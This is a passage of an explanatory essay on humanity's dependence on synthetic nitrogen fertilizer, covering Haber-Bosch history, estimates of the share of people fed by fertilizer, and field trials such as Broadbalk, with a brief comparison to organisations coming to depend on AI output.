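# Synthetic fertilizer as a precedent for technologies society cannot abandon

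## How farming came to depend on manufactured nitrogen

Factories make ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen through the Haber-Bosch process. They turn most of the ammonia into synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, chiefly urea, which supplies crops with a nutrient they need. Commercial production began in Germany in 1913. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (2008) estimates that around half of humanity depended on the fertilizer for food by 2008.

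Farmers still know how to grow crops without synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, and organic farms do it every season. But people need more food than they did in 1913. Fertilizer is therefore a test case for the idea that a society can lose the ability to give up a technology even while keeping every skill it had before.

### Why crops run short of nitrogen

Plants need more nitrogen than any other soil nutrient. They use it to build protein, which is about 16 percent nitrogen by weight. Animals and people get their nitrogen by eating plants or animals that ate plants.

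Nitrogen gas makes up about 78 percent of the air, but crops can still run short of nitrogen because plants cannot use the gas directly. Its atoms are joined in pairs by a triple bond that takes a great deal of energy to break, and plants cannot break it. They rely on reactive nitrogen, the chemical forms they can use, which they take up mostly as ammonium and nitrate from the soil. In nature, only certain microbes and lightning turn nitrogen gas into reactive nitrogen, and only in limited amounts. Einarsson (2024) explains in *Nitrogen in the Food System* that this scarcity is usually a main limit on plant growth in the wild.

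Farms constantly lose nitrogen. It leaves in the crops they sell, rain washes nitrate into streams, and soil microbes turn some of it back into gas. Einarsson therefore distinguishes new nitrogen, taken from the air, from recycled nitrogen such as manure. Manure returns to the land only the nitrogen that the animals ate, minus what is lost along the way. Farmers still need new nitrogen to replace the losses, however carefully they spread manure.

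### Where the nitrogen came from before 1913

For thousands of years, farmers' source of nitrogen was legumes such as peas, lentils, vetches, clover and alfalfa. Bacteria living in symbiosis with these plants convert nitrogen gas into ammonium. Farmers knew that grain grew better after clover long before anyone could explain why.

Supplying nitrogen with legumes takes a lot of land. In Einarsson's worked example, a farm plants a fifth of its area with legumes that fix 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year, and free-living soil microbes add another 10 kilograms per hectare everywhere. The average over the whole farm is about 30 kilograms per hectare. Modern farms often apply 100 to 200 kilograms of synthetic nitrogen per hectare. A farmer who plants more clover to close that gap has less land for wheat.

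Livestock eased the problem by moving nitrogen from pasture to grain fields. Animals grazed wide areas, and farmers spread the manure on the smaller area where they grew grain. Farmers also returned human waste and crop residues to the soil. When European and North American farmers of the 18th and 19th centuries fed their animals clover and alfalfa, the manure carried newly fixed nitrogen to other crops, and yields rose.

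Some societies also drew on nitrogen stored in the soil. When settlers ploughed the North American prairie, organic matter that had built up over a very long time began to decay. At its peak, probably in the late 1800s, this decay released nearly as much nitrogen each year as farmers now apply to the same land in fertilizer. Einarsson compares this to living on savings, which can last for decades, or even a century, but eventually run out.

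Nineteenth-century farmers could also buy nitrogen. Peru exported guano, the droppings of seabirds, and Chile exported saltpeter, a natural sodium nitrate from its northern desert. Gasworks sold ammonia recovered from coal. Makers of explosives wanted the same materials.

### Crookes's warning

In his 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, the British chemist William Crookes argued that these supplies would soon fail. He put the world's bread-eaters at 516.5 million, growing by more than 6 million a year. The United States, the largest exporter of wheat, had almost no unploughed prairie left. If every wheat-growing country planted all its suitable land, he estimated, the extra harvest would keep up with population until 1931.

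After that, more bread would have to come from higher yields, which needed nitrogen. Crookes took his figures from Rothamsted, an experimental farm in England. One field there had grown wheat for thirteen years without manure and averaged 11.9 bushels an acre (a bushel of wheat weighs about 27 kilograms). Over the next thirteen years, with sodium nitrate and other minerals, it averaged 36.4 bushels. Crookes credited the whole gain to the nitrate, which probably overstated its effect, since the field had also received the other minerals.

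From that ratio he calculated that raising the world's average wheat yield from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre would take about 12 million tons of nitrate a year. Chile was exporting 1.2 million. On a liberal estimate, the Chilean beds might last fifty years at a million tons a year, but only about four at the rate the wheat fields would need.

Crookes considered the existing alternatives and found them all inadequate. Guano was nearly gone. Europe's gasworks together yielded at most 400,000 tons of ammonia fertilizer a year. Land planted with clover too often turned "clover sick" and barren. British towns flushed nitrogen worth £16 million a year into the sea, and nobody had an effective general method of returning it to the fields. Crookes therefore called on chemists to fix nitrogen from the air. He thought electric sparks powered by Niagara Falls could produce nitrate for £5 per ton, compared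 with £7 10s for Chilean nitrate.

Crookes counted only wheat eaters and presented the danger as a threat to the dominance of the white race, but his nitrogen arithmetic does not depend on that premise. Sodium nitrate is about one-sixth nitrogen by weight, so his 12 million tons of it held roughly 2 million tonnes of nitrogen. Farmers now apply nearly sixty times as much nitrogen each year across all crops.

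### From a laboratory bench to a factory

The method that succeeded came from Fritz Haber, a professor of physical chemistry at Karlsruhe. He found that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine into ammonia at high pressure if the right catalyst was present (a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up). Haber filed a patent in October 1908. On 2 July 1909 Carl Bosch and Alwin Mittasch, two chemists from the German company BASF, came to his laboratory to see the apparatus run. It needed a repair, and Bosch had to leave before it was fixed, but Mittasch stayed and watched it produce liquid ammonia for about five hours.

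BASF's managers hesitated because the process required a pressure of about 100 atmospheres. According to Smil (1999), the head of the company's laboratories was horrified, because a vessel at seven atmospheres had blown up there the day before. Bosch, who had begun his career as a metallurgist, believed that the steel industry could supply what was needed. He got the job of making the process work on an industrial scale.

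Bosch recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), that he needed cheap gases, a practical catalyst and a vessel that would not fail. Haber's best catalyst was osmium. The world's supply was only a few kilograms, but BASF bought it up. Meanwhile, its chemists ran small test reactors day and night, in a search that grew to some 20,000 experiments, and settled on iron mixed with small amounts of other substances.

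The reactor vessel was harder to build. The first two large steel tubes burst after 80 hours. Bosch examined the steel and found that hot, compressed hydrogen had seeped into it and removed the carbon that gave it strength. No affordable lining would keep the hydrogen out, so he let it through and replaced the single wall with two layers. A thin liner of soft steel held the gas in, while a strong outer jacket withstood the pressure. Small holes drilled in the jacket let the hydrogen that seeped through the liner escape before it could do damage.

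BASF began commercial production on 9 September 1913 at Oppau, near Ludwigshafen. By 1914, according to American Scientist, the plant was making 20 tons of usable nitrogen a day. Then war broke out, the Royal Navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, and Oppau switched from fertilizer to explosives.

### What happens in an ammonia plant

Modern plants still follow the same sequence. The operator first needs hydrogen. Bosch got it from coal, by way of water gas, a mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide. Most producers now use natural gas. Nitrogen comes from ordinary air. The operator then cleans the mixture, because carbon monoxide and sulphur ruin the iron catalyst, compresses it and passes it over the hot catalyst. In Bosch's plants this meant temperatures of at least 400 to 450°C and, in time, pressures of around 200 atmospheres. Each molecule of nitrogen joins with three of hydrogen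 to give two of ammonia:

N₂ + 3 H₂ → 2 NH₃

Only a small part of the gas reacts on each pass, so the plant draws off the ammonia and recycles the rest with fresh gas added. A further step combines ammonia with carbon dioxide to make urea, which farmers can store and spread as a solid.

The reaction itself gives off a little heat, so nearly all the energy goes into making the hydrogen. This is why natural gas accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the cost of producing nitrogen fertilizer, according to the International Fertilizer Association's *Medium-Term Fertilizer Outlook 2026-2030* (2026). Fixing a kilogram of nitrogen takes at least 32 megajoules, about the energy in a litre of petrol. Einarsson estimates that the industry uses 1 to 2 percent of the world's primary energy.

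### How use grew

Legumes and soil microbes remained agriculture's main source of new nitrogen until about 1960, nearly half a century after Oppau opened. Use of synthetic nitrogen grew about tenfold between 1960 and 2020, and since about 1980 synthetic nitrogen has made up more than half of the nitrogen reaching the world's cropland.

According to IFA, the world used 118.3 million tonnes of fertilizer nitrogen in the 2024/25 season, up from 109.3 million five years earlier. In November 2025, before fighting nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, to fertilizer shipments, IFA forecast 118.9 million for 2025/26.

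Harvests grew along with fertilizer use. According to Einarsson's figures, the nitrogen in the world's cropland harvest roughly quadrupled between 1961 and 2020, while cropland area grew by only 17 percent. Population rose from three billion to eight billion, and the protein supply per person rose from 61 to 85 grams a day. Better crop varieties, more irrigation and pesticides also raised harvests, and farmers would still have these without fertilizer.

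### The argument from scale

The history suggests a general argument about technologies that people cannot abandon. It has four steps.

1. A technology raises output above what the older methods could produce.
2. The number of people who live on that output grows to match it, and so do the commitments they make on the strength of it.
3. People still know the older methods, but those methods cannot supply the new volume.
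4. Society therefore cannot withdraw the technology without leaving some people's needs unmet.

Smil came close to stating the full argument in 1999. He wrote that the world's population could not have grown from 1.6 billion to six billion without the Haber-Bosch process, and that even the most diligent recycling of waste and the widest planting of legumes could not supply enough nitrogen for poor, crowded countries with little land. Ekstrand (1920) gave an early version of the third step in the *Award ceremony speech* for Haber's Nobel Prize, observing that returning crop waste to the soil keeps its fertility level, while a substantially larger harvest needs added fertilizer.

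The argument is easier to test if we distinguish three quantities. Actual output is what people produce with the technology in use. Required output is the minimum that would meet people's current needs and commitments. Fallback capacity is what people with all the relevant skills could produce without the technology. Withdrawal means ending the technology's use, by choice or by force, suddenly or over years. It is possible only while fallback capacity is at least as large as required output.

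Society depends on a technology by scale when required output has risen above fallback capacity, even though people still have the older skills. For example, the staff of a hospital laundry all know how to wash a sheet by hand, but they could not wash several thousand a day if the machines stopped. Dependence by lost skill arises when fallback capacity has fallen because people no longer know how to do the work. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for years may be unable to cross her own city with a paper map, even though she makes no more trips than before. Lessons would solve the driver's problem, but the hospital would need many more workers or fewer sheets to wash.

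For fertilizer, the first step is hard to dispute. The second is less certain, because much of the added output went into richer diets. Livestock eat about three-quarters of the nitrogen harvested from cropland, and Smil himself noted that rich countries could use much less fertilizer if they ate fewer animals and stopped overproducing. People may therefore need much less than farms now produce.

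The third step depends on a number that nobody can take directly from the historical record, because a farmer without fertilizer today would still have modern seed, unlike a farmer in 1900. The fourth step depends on how much time people have. Cheap fertilizer freed farmers from rotating grain with legumes and let them keep livestock far from the fields that grow the feed, so some regions now have more manure than they can use. Farmers could reverse much of this over a few decades, but not before the next planting.

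The same question now arises for AI, because organisations use it to produce more code, text and analysis than their staff could alone. Customers may come to rely on the extra output, and organisations may set budgets that depend on it. If so, keeping every human skill in practice would not be enough to let people give up AI.

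## What the estimate that half of humanity depends on fertilizer measures

Researchers estimate how many people depend on synthetic nitrogen in different ways, some by following nitrogen from the field to the plate, others by comparing the present population with the one that farmers could feed without ammonia plants. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) compares the best-known estimates and finds that they tend to fall between 40 and 50 percent of humanity. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because changing one assumption can change an estimate substantially. The figure describes where the nitrogen in today's food comes from, but people often read it as a prediction of how many would starve if ammonia production stopped.

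### Following nitrogen from field to food

*Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture* (Smil, 1999) gives a nitrogen budget for the mid-1990s. The protein in the food available to the world's consumers contained 24.5 million tonnes of nitrogen a year. About 21 million tonnes, or 85 percent, came from cropland, either in plant foods or through animals that ate crops. Pastures and aquatic foods supplied the rest.

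Smil then estimated that about half of the nitrogen in crops came from factories, most likely between 44 and 51 percent. Multiplying 0.85 by that range gives 0.37 to 0.43, so manufactured ammonia supplied the nitrogen in roughly 40 percent of the world's dietary protein.

The last step converts the amount of protein into a number of people. Smil's figure means that fertilizer supplies as much protein as 40 percent of the world's people would eat if everyone ate the average amount. That 40 percent is not a separate group living on fertilizer, because nearly everyone eats some protein containing nitrogen from synthetic fertilizer and some containing nitrogen from other sources.

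Fertilizer's share of the nitrogen in crops is the least certain number in the calculation. *Global nitrogen budgets in cereals* provides a check by estimating the sources of nitrogen in all the maize, rice and wheat harvested worldwide between 1961 and 2010. Fertilizer supplied 48 percent, microbes that fix nitrogen without a legume partner about 24 percent, manure 14 percent, deposition from the air 6 percent and the soil's reserves 4 percent. Fertilizer use rose steeply over the period, so its share was presumably above 48 percent by the end.

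*Cropland nutrient balance*, a newer budget from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) with data up to 2023, puts fertilizer at 56 percent of all the nitrogen reaching cropland in the latest decade, up from 31 percent in the 1960s. If cropland still supplies 85 percent of food protein, Smil's method now attributes about 48 percent of food protein (0.85 × 0.56) to fertilizer. In a world of eight billion, that equals the protein eaten by 3.8 billion people.

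### Comparing the world with one that has no fertilizer

Smil tried a different method in the same lecture. In 1900 farmers used almost no mined or manufactured nitrogen, and they fed 1.625 billion people from about 850 million hectares. By the late 1990s the world had 1.5 billion hectares of cropland. At the yields of 1900 that area would feed about 2.9 billion people, or 3.2 billion with the food from grazing and fisheries. The actual population was six billion, so 47 percent would have gone unfed, and the rest would have eaten the meagre diet of 1900. On the average diet of the 1990s, the land would have fed only 2.4 billion, leaving 60 percent unfed.

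This comparison keeps seed, machinery and irrigation as they were in 1900, so it attributes to fertilizer the gains from everything farmers have learned since. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, by Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues, allows for those other improvements by assuming that they would have raised productivity by 20 percent between 1950 and 2000 without additional nitrogen. It then compares the world's actual population with the population that farming could have supported without the Haber-Bosch process. The difference was 44 percent of humanity in 2000 and 48 percent in 2008.

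The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 20 percent increase. The article also reports that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. Raising 1.9 by 20 percent gives about 2.3 people, or 53 percent of 4.3. That leaves 47 percent dependent on synthetic nitrogen, close to the article's result for 2008. The same rough calculation gives very different answers under other assumptions.

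| Gain in productivity from other improvements | People per hectare without synthetic nitrogen | Share of the 2008 population that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 56% |
| 20% | 2.3 | 47% |
| 50% | 2.9 | 34% |
| 100% | 3.8 | 12% |

Erisman and colleagues give no derivation for the 20 percent. They acknowledge that changes in cropping methods, machinery and plant breeding make it hard to estimate the share of people who depend on fertilizer, and cite the long-term field experiments that Stewart and colleagues reviewed in 2005 as independent evidence.

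The improvements work together, which is part of the difficulty. Norman Borlaug, who developed high-yielding wheat, said in his 1970 Nobel speech that the new dwarf varieties of wheat and rice were the catalysts of the Green Revolution and fertilizer was its fuel. The new varieties would have raised yields less without plenty of nitrogen, and the old ones would have made poorer use of it, so any division of the credit between breeding and fertilizer is partly a convention.

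### Counting people country by country

In 2023 Lorenzo Rosa of the Carnegie Institution for Science and Paolo Gabrielli of ETH Zurich published a more detailed estimate, which they summarise in Rural 21's *Producing nitrogen fertiliser with net-zero CO₂ emissions*. From the synthetic nitrogen that each country's farmers used in 2019, they subtracted losses from fields and losses between the farm and the consumer. They then compared the remainder with the nitrogen in an average person's diet. Worldwide, 107 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen produced food for 3.8 billion people, about 49 percent of the population at the time.

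India's fertilizer fed the most people, 646 million, followed by China's with 530 million and America's with 480 million. China used the most nitrogen, 27 million tonnes, compared with 19 million in India and 12 million in the United States. A tonne on American fields therefore fed about twice as many people as a tonne on Chinese fields. The American total is larger than the country's population, presumably because it includes people abroad who eat American crops.

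Rosa and Gabrielli also looked at trade, which the older estimates leave out. They found that 1.07 billion people eat food that relies on imported fertilizer, and another 710 million rely on fertilizer made domestically from imported natural gas, for a total of 1.78 billion. They warn that food shortages would spread without this trade. But the total measures how many people are exposed, not how many would be left without food, because a country that lost its usual supplier could buy elsewhere at a higher price, and its farmers could spread what they had more thinly.

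Estimates of this kind compare the nitrogen delivered in food with the amount each person eats, so the number of people "fed by fertilizer" rises when people eat less protein. Gabrielli and Rosa put the median protein intake at 84 grams a day and the recommended intake at roughly 50 grams. If everyone ate 50 grams, the fertilizer that now feeds 3.8 billion people would feed around six billion, even though humanity could then manage with less of it. The estimate measures how many people a given amount of fertilizer feeds, which is a poor guide to how much fertilizer people need.

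### Nitrogen lost between field and plate

Most fertilizer nitrogen never ends up in the food people eat. In 2005, according to Erisman and colleagues, farmers used about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen from the Haber-Bosch process, while people consumed only 17 million tonnes in crops, dairy products and meat. The 17 million is probably just the part that came from fertilizer, since Smil had counted 24.5 million tonnes in all food a decade earlier. Gabrielli and Rosa estimate that about 20 percent of synthetic nitrogen ends up feeding people. Einarsson divides the nitrogen in food by all new nitrogen, including what legumes fix, and gets 19 percent for 2013, down from 22 percent in 1961.

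The largest nitrogen losses begin in the field. FAO estimates that in 2023 the world's harvested crops contained 55 percent as much nitrogen as farmers and natural processes had added to cropland. The surplus was 85 million tonnes, compared with an average of 102 million tonnes of fertilizer nitrogen that farmers applied each year over the latest decade.

The next loss is in livestock, which excrete most of the nitrogen in their feed. Some food then spoils or is thrown away. People excrete the nitrogen they eat, about 30 to 40 million tonnes a year worldwide, and Einarsson estimates that only a few percent of it returns to farmland.

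On this evidence, the 48 percent figure overstates how much fertilizer people need, because it measures actual output, which is larger than required output. It counts the nitrogen used to produce all the protein people now buy, including protein well beyond their requirements.

But farmers cannot prevent all nitrogen losses. Nitrate also washes out of fields that get their nitrogen from clover or manure, and no animal turns all its feed into meat. Einarsson's review finds that better techniques and a better distribution of farming could cut the food system's future nitrogen losses to 30 to 50 percent below business as usual without any change in diet. A cut of that size in the 2023 cropland surplus alone would save 26 to 43 million tonnes a year, between a quarter and two-fifths of present fertilizer use. Eating less meat would save more. Better techniques could therefore considerably reduce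 the world's dependence on fertilizer, but would not end it.

### Synthetic nitrogen in manure

Another flaw in the estimates has the opposite effect, understating dependence on fertilizer. Nitrogen budgets count manure as a separate source, but fertilizer supplied much of the nitrogen in the crops that the animals ate. Our World in Data notes that before the Haber-Bosch process, societies could keep only small numbers of animals and had little manure to spread. Farmers have far more manure now because synthetic nitrogen enabled them to grow feed for much larger herds.

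A short calculation gives a sense of the scale. Fertilizer supplies 56 percent of the nitrogen reaching cropland, and manure has supplied 20 percent on average since 1961. Suppose that the nitrogen in manure comes from ammonia plants in the same proportion as the nitrogen in crops, and call that proportion *s*. Then

*s* = 0.56 + 0.20 × *s*

which gives *s* = 0.70. Multiplying by Smil's 0.85 puts 60 percent of dietary protein down to ammonia plants, compared with 48 percent when manure counts as a separate source. The true figure is probably somewhat lower than 60, because many animals graze on grass that nobody has fertilized. Einarsson's totals point to a similar result. He puts all the nitrogen that agriculture newly fixes each year, in factories and by legumes and microbes, at about 150 to 170 million tonnes, and roughly two-thirds of that is synthetic.

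A stricter rule would count only the fertilizer that ends up in the crop it was applied to. According to *Self-fertilizing crops*, a review of attempts to breed plants that fix their own nitrogen, farmers apply about 115 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen a year, and harvested crops take up about 35 percent of it. That is about 40 million tonnes, while the world harvest contains about 99 million tonnes of nitrogen, according to FAO. By this rule, fertilizer directly accounts for only about 40 percent of crop nitrogen and around 35 percent of dietary protein.

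So the answer for the same farms can be 35, 48 or 60 percent, depending only on how the researcher treats nitrogen that has already been through the soil or an animal. *State of the art in eukaryotic nitrogenase engineering* cites the biogeochemist Robert Howarth for an even higher figure, that over 80 percent of the nitrogen in the average human body comes from the Haber-Bosch process. Tracing manure back to its source does not bring the share close to 80 percent.

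The origin of manure matters most when estimating what farmers could fall back on without synthetic fertilizer. If fertilizer ran out, farmers would have nearly the usual amount of manure in the first year, because their animals would still be eating the previous harvest. The next harvest would be smaller and would feed fewer animals, whose manure would return less nitrogen to the fields. Harvests would keep shrinking until they matched the nitrogen that legumes and soil microbes could supply. Counting all of today's manure as a fallback therefore includes nitrogen that came from fertilizer.

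### Rich countries and crowded ones

World averages combine places where fertilizer lets people eat more meat with places where it gives them enough to eat. According to Smil's lecture, people in rich countries in the mid-1990s had almost 100 grams of protein available a day, including about 55 grams from animal foods. People in low-income countries had about 66 grams, including 18 from animal foods.

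Smil therefore made a separate estimate for low-income countries, where fertilizer did more than enrich the diet. Their farmers used about two-thirds of the world's synthetic nitrogen, which made up about 55 percent of the nitrogen reaching their fields. Crops supplied at least 92 percent of the protein in their food. Multiplying 0.55 by 0.92 gives about half, which was equivalent to feeding at least 2.2 billion people, or roughly 40 percent of humanity in 1996. This share matches his estimate for the whole world, but the dependence was more serious because these people had barely enough protein on average, and many had less. In *Nitrogen and Food Production*, Smil (2002) made a more cautious claim that fertilizer made the difference between malnutrition and an adequate diet for at least a third of humanity.

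Differences in arable land per person explain much of the contrast. The low-income countries that relied on fertilizer about as heavily as China all had more than 50 million people and less than 0.2 hectares of arable land per person. Pakistan had 0.19 hectares, India 0.18, Indonesia 0.12, Bangladesh 0.09 and Egypt, which also imported a great deal of food, 0.05.

China itself had 0.11 hectares per person, so each hectare had to support about nine people. The economist John Lossing Buck surveyed Chinese farms in the early 20th century, when farmers recycled waste carefully and grew legumes but had almost no manufactured fertilizer. Those farms supported about 5.5 people per hectare on an overwhelmingly vegetarian diet. Farms using the same methods with modern seed would do better, but they would have to feed two-thirds more people per hectare to support the population of the 1990s.

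A country can depend heavily on fertilizer and still waste a lot of it. According to FAO, Asian farmers used 60 percent of the world's mineral nitrogen fertilizer over the latest decade. Yet in 2023 Asia's harvest contained only 45 percent as much nitrogen as its cropland received, leaving a surplus of 95 kilograms per hectare, mainly because of China and India. Those two countries could probably use much less fertilizer without harming their harvests much, but they could not give it up entirely.

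Farmers in the Americas depend less on synthetic fertilizer. Their legumes, chiefly soybeans, now fix 22 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, slightly more than the 21 million tonnes the farmers apply as fertilizer. They also have more land per person and export a large part of what they grow.

In Africa, fertilizer accounts for only 38 percent of the nitrogen reaching cropland, and the nitrogen surplus in 2023 was 13 kilograms per hectare. Crops there remove more phosphorus and potassium than farmers put back, so the soil is losing fertility. Measured by fertilizer's share of nitrogen, African countries would count among the world's least dependent on it, because their farmers could never get enough. Smil found that protein supplies in most of sub-Saharan Africa were inadequate.

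### Attribution and forecast

The estimates sound more alike than they are because writers switch between different claims when describing them. Smil wrote in *Nature* that without ammonia synthesis "almost two-fifths of the world's population would not be here". Erisman and colleagues credited nitrogen fertilizer with supporting around four billion of the people born since 1908, or 42 percent of all births. *Toward net zero emissions nitrogen fertilizers*, Carnegie Science's announcement of Rosa and Gabrielli's study, says that nearly four billion people "rely on" food grown with synthetic nitrogen.

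Testing Smil's claim would require knowing what people would have done over a whole century without the Haber-Bosch process. Our World in Data considers whether legumes or recycled waste could have filled the gap and finds it very unlikely. Legumes, for example, yielded less than half as much as cereals in 19th-century western Europe, so farmers had little reason to plant more of them. But chemists would have had good reason to keep looking for another industrial process, as Crookes urged them to in 1898. Fewer people might have been born, or a similar number might have eaten less meat.

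Fertilizer's share of crop nitrogen is not enough to predict what would happen if people stopped using fertilizer now. As Einarsson explains, each additional kilogram of fertilizer adds less to the harvest than the one before. A field that gets half its nitrogen from fertilizer would therefore not necessarily lose half its grain without it. The soil also holds reserves of nitrogen, which would limit losses in the first seasons and then run down. The first harvest without fertilizer could well fall by less than fertilizer's share of the nitrogen. Later harvests could be worse, as the soil's reserves and the supply of manure both declined.

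How many people go hungry after a fall in the harvest depends on how the remaining food is used and shared, as well as on the size of the fall. Smil calculated that if everyone shared food equally and ate a frugal but adequate diet, world harvests could be about 10 percent lower than in the late 1990s and still provide enough protein. He thought this was extremely unlikely to happen. In practice, a shortage raises prices, and people who already spend most of their income on food go without first. A small fall in output could therefore do serious harm, but people could survive a much larger one if rich countries fed less grain to animals and poor countries could buy the grain this freed.

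Smil's scenario of a frugal world comes closer than any of the headline figures to testing for dependence by scale, because it starts from what people need. He concluded that even in that world, ammonia plants would have to supply at least one-third of the nitrogen in the world's harvest. He assumed that harvests could fall by only a tenth, which is cautious given how much of the crop goes to livestock, and a bigger change in diets would reduce the need for ammonia further. The test also requires comparing that need with fallback capacity, which nobody can work out from a nitrogen budget.

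## Field trials that leave nitrogen out

Agronomists can measure part of fallback capacity directly by growing the same crop with and without nitrogen on neighbouring plots. In the longest-running trials, wheat that never gets nitrogen yields a small fraction of what fertilized wheat does. Yet organic farms, which use no synthetic nitrogen, harvest about three-quarters as much grain per hectare as conventional farms. They do this by bringing in nitrogen from manure and legumes, so fallback capacity depends largely on whether every farm could do the same.

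### Broadbalk

In autumn 1843 John Bennet Lawes, a landowner and fertilizer manufacturer, and the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert sowed winter wheat on Broadbalk, a field at Rothamsted. They wanted to know how long the soil could keep producing wheat and which nutrient would run out first. The German chemist Justus von Liebig had just claimed that crops could get enough nitrogen from the air, and the Broadbalk harvests helped refute him.

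The field consists of strips about 300 metres long. Since 1852 most of them have had a fixed treatment, repeated every year, though Rothamsted's scientists have changed some treatments to keep the trial relevant to modern farming. One strip has never received anything. Another gets the other main nutrients but no nitrogen, which makes it the better baseline for measuring what nitrogen does. Poulton, Johnston and colleagues, in *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*, report these average yields for a modern wheat variety between 2013 and 2018, grown as the second wheat crop after a two-year break:

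| Nitrogen applied each year (kg per hectare) | Wheat yield (tonnes per hectare) | Share of the highest yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| 48 | 3.1 | 37% |
| 96 | 4.9 | 58% |
| 144 | 6.0 | 71% |
| 192 | 7.2 | 85% |
| 240 | 7.1 | 84% |
| 288 | 8.4 | 100% |

Without nitrogen, the crop was 88 percent smaller than at the highest rate. The other nutrients alone added little to the 0.9 tonnes produced by the strip that received nothing. But nitrogen was also less effective without them. A strip given 192 kilograms of nitrogen and nothing else yielded 3.3 tonnes, less than half as much as the strip with the full mixture.

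Lawes and Gilbert did not randomize or repeat their treatments, so differences in the soil between strips can look like effects of fertilizer. The slight dip at 240 kilograms is well within the margin of error. The gap between one tonne and eight is much too large for soil differences to explain.

Broadbalk also provides evidence of how much modern seed would help farmers without fertilizer. In 1968 Rothamsted replaced its old long-strawed wheat with a short-strawed variety, and yields roughly doubled on the manured strip and on most of the strips that received nitrogen. The unfertilized strip gained less, and in recent years it has produced about a tonne per hectare, as it did a century ago. Modern varieties therefore add a great deal to what farmers could grow without synthetic fertilizer if they have another source of nitrogen, such as manure, and very little otherwise. Erisman and colleagues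 assume that other improvements would have added 20 percent without more nitrogen, which falls between these two cases.

### American trials and the 30 to 50 percent estimate

Two of the oldest American trials are Sanborn Field in Missouri, begun in 1888, and the Magruder Plots in Oklahoma, begun in 1892. In *The contribution of commercial fertilizer nutrients to food production*, Stewart, Dibb and colleagues (2005) calculated how much of the harvest in such trials was due to fertilizer by subtracting the unfertilized plot's yield from the fertilized plot's. Fertilizer accounted for 62 percent of the wheat yield at Sanborn over a century and 40 percent at Magruder over 71 years. Oklahoma's dry climate probably explains some of the difference, because a crop short of water cannot make full use of nitrogen.

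Stewart and colleagues concluded that the common estimate, at least 30 to 50 percent of crop yield from commercial fertilizer, was reasonable and perhaps conservative. That range is similar to estimates of the share of people fertilizer feeds, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. The trials measure the effects of phosphorus and potassium as well as nitrogen. They also compare a fertilized plot with one that receives no fertilizer, whereas a farmer who could not buy nitrogen would spread manure and plant clover.

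### The first harvest and later ones

A field that loses its fertilizer takes more than one season to fall to Broadbalk's level. In 15 trials on commercial wheat fields in England in the 1990s, plots that went without nitrogen for one season yielded 5.0 tonnes per hectare. Broadbalk plots that had gone without it for well over a century averaged 1.7 tonnes when the wheat followed other crops. Plots given plenty of nitrogen yielded about 9.1 tonnes both on the commercial fields and at Broadbalk. Leaving out nitrogen therefore reduced yields by 45 percent in the first season and 81 percent in the long run.

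Some of the fertilizer from earlier years stays in the soil, in roots, stubble and organic matter, and feeds later crops. *The legacy effect of synthetic N fertiliser* (Vonk, Hijbeek and colleagues, 2022) measured this carry-over in nine long-term cereal experiments in Europe and the United States. In some, researchers had stopped fertilizing a small part of a plot for one season, but in most they had used fertilizer labelled with a rare form of nitrogen to tell that year's dose from nitrogen already in the soil. On average, crops took up 44 percent of the fertilizer nitrogen in the season it was applied. The figure rose to 66 percent when researchers compared plots fertilized for years with plots left unfertilized for just as long. A trial that leaves out fertilizer for a single season therefore shows only about two-thirds of the nitrogen that the crop would eventually lose without it.

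The carry-over may not explain the whole gap between 5.0 and 1.7 tonnes. When scientists withheld nitrogen for a season from a Broadbalk plot that had been getting 192 kilograms a year, the crop took up at most 29 kilograms more nitrogen per hectare than one on the plot that had never had any. Weeds made the result hard to interpret, but it suggests the commercial fields also had richer soil to begin with.

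If farmers stopped applying nitrogen to a field they had fertilized for decades, yields would probably decline gradually. British studies with labelled nitrogen, cited by Vonk and colleagues, found that soil microbes release about 10 percent of a dose in the second year, 3 percent of what remains in the third and 1 percent a year after that. The remnants of 30 or 40 doses add up, even though each contributes almost nothing. The nine experiments were all in temperate climates, so they are little help in predicting how quickly tropical soils would become depleted.

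### Diminishing returns

A made-up example shows how much it matters that each extra kilogram of nitrogen adds less grain than the last. Suppose that the yield of a field, in tonnes per hectare, is

yield = 4 + 0.04N − 0.0001N²

where N is the nitrogen applied, in kilograms per hectare. The 4 is what the field yields without fertilizer. The next term adds 40 kilograms of grain for each kilogram of nitrogen, and the last term takes back a growing part of that gain.

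| Nitrogen (kg per hectare) | Yield (tonnes per hectare) | Loss compared with 200 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.00 | none |
| 150 | 7.75 | 3% |
| 100 | 7.00 | 12.5% |
| 50 | 5.75 | 28% |
| 0 | 4.00 | 50% |

In this example, halving the nitrogen reduces the crop by an eighth, while removing it reduces the crop by half. The loss equals 0.0001 times the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples the loss. A farmer who loses one tonne by halving the dose would lose four by applying none, though someone who saw only the first loss might expect two.

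Broadbalk's yields follow the same pattern, but the losses are larger. Cutting nitrogen from 288 to 144 kilograms reduces the yield by 29 percent, and cutting it to zero reduces the yield by 88 percent. Broadbalk's strips have adjusted to their treatments over many years, whereas the 4 tonnes in the formula are closer to what a farmer would harvest in the first year without fertilizer. That harvest would shrink as the soil's reserves ran down.

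We can therefore infer little about a total cut from a partial one. A country whose harvest barely changes when it uses 10 percent less fertilizer may still depend heavily on the rest.

The curve also means that the harm from a shortage depends on who goes without. Suppose two of the fields in the example normally get 200 kilograms each, but only half the total is available. Together the two farmers harvest 14 tonnes instead of 16 if they share it equally, and 12 if one of them buys it all. In much of Africa, farmers already apply so little that they are on the steep part of the curve, where losing even a few kilograms can reduce the harvest a lot.

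### What organic farms harvest

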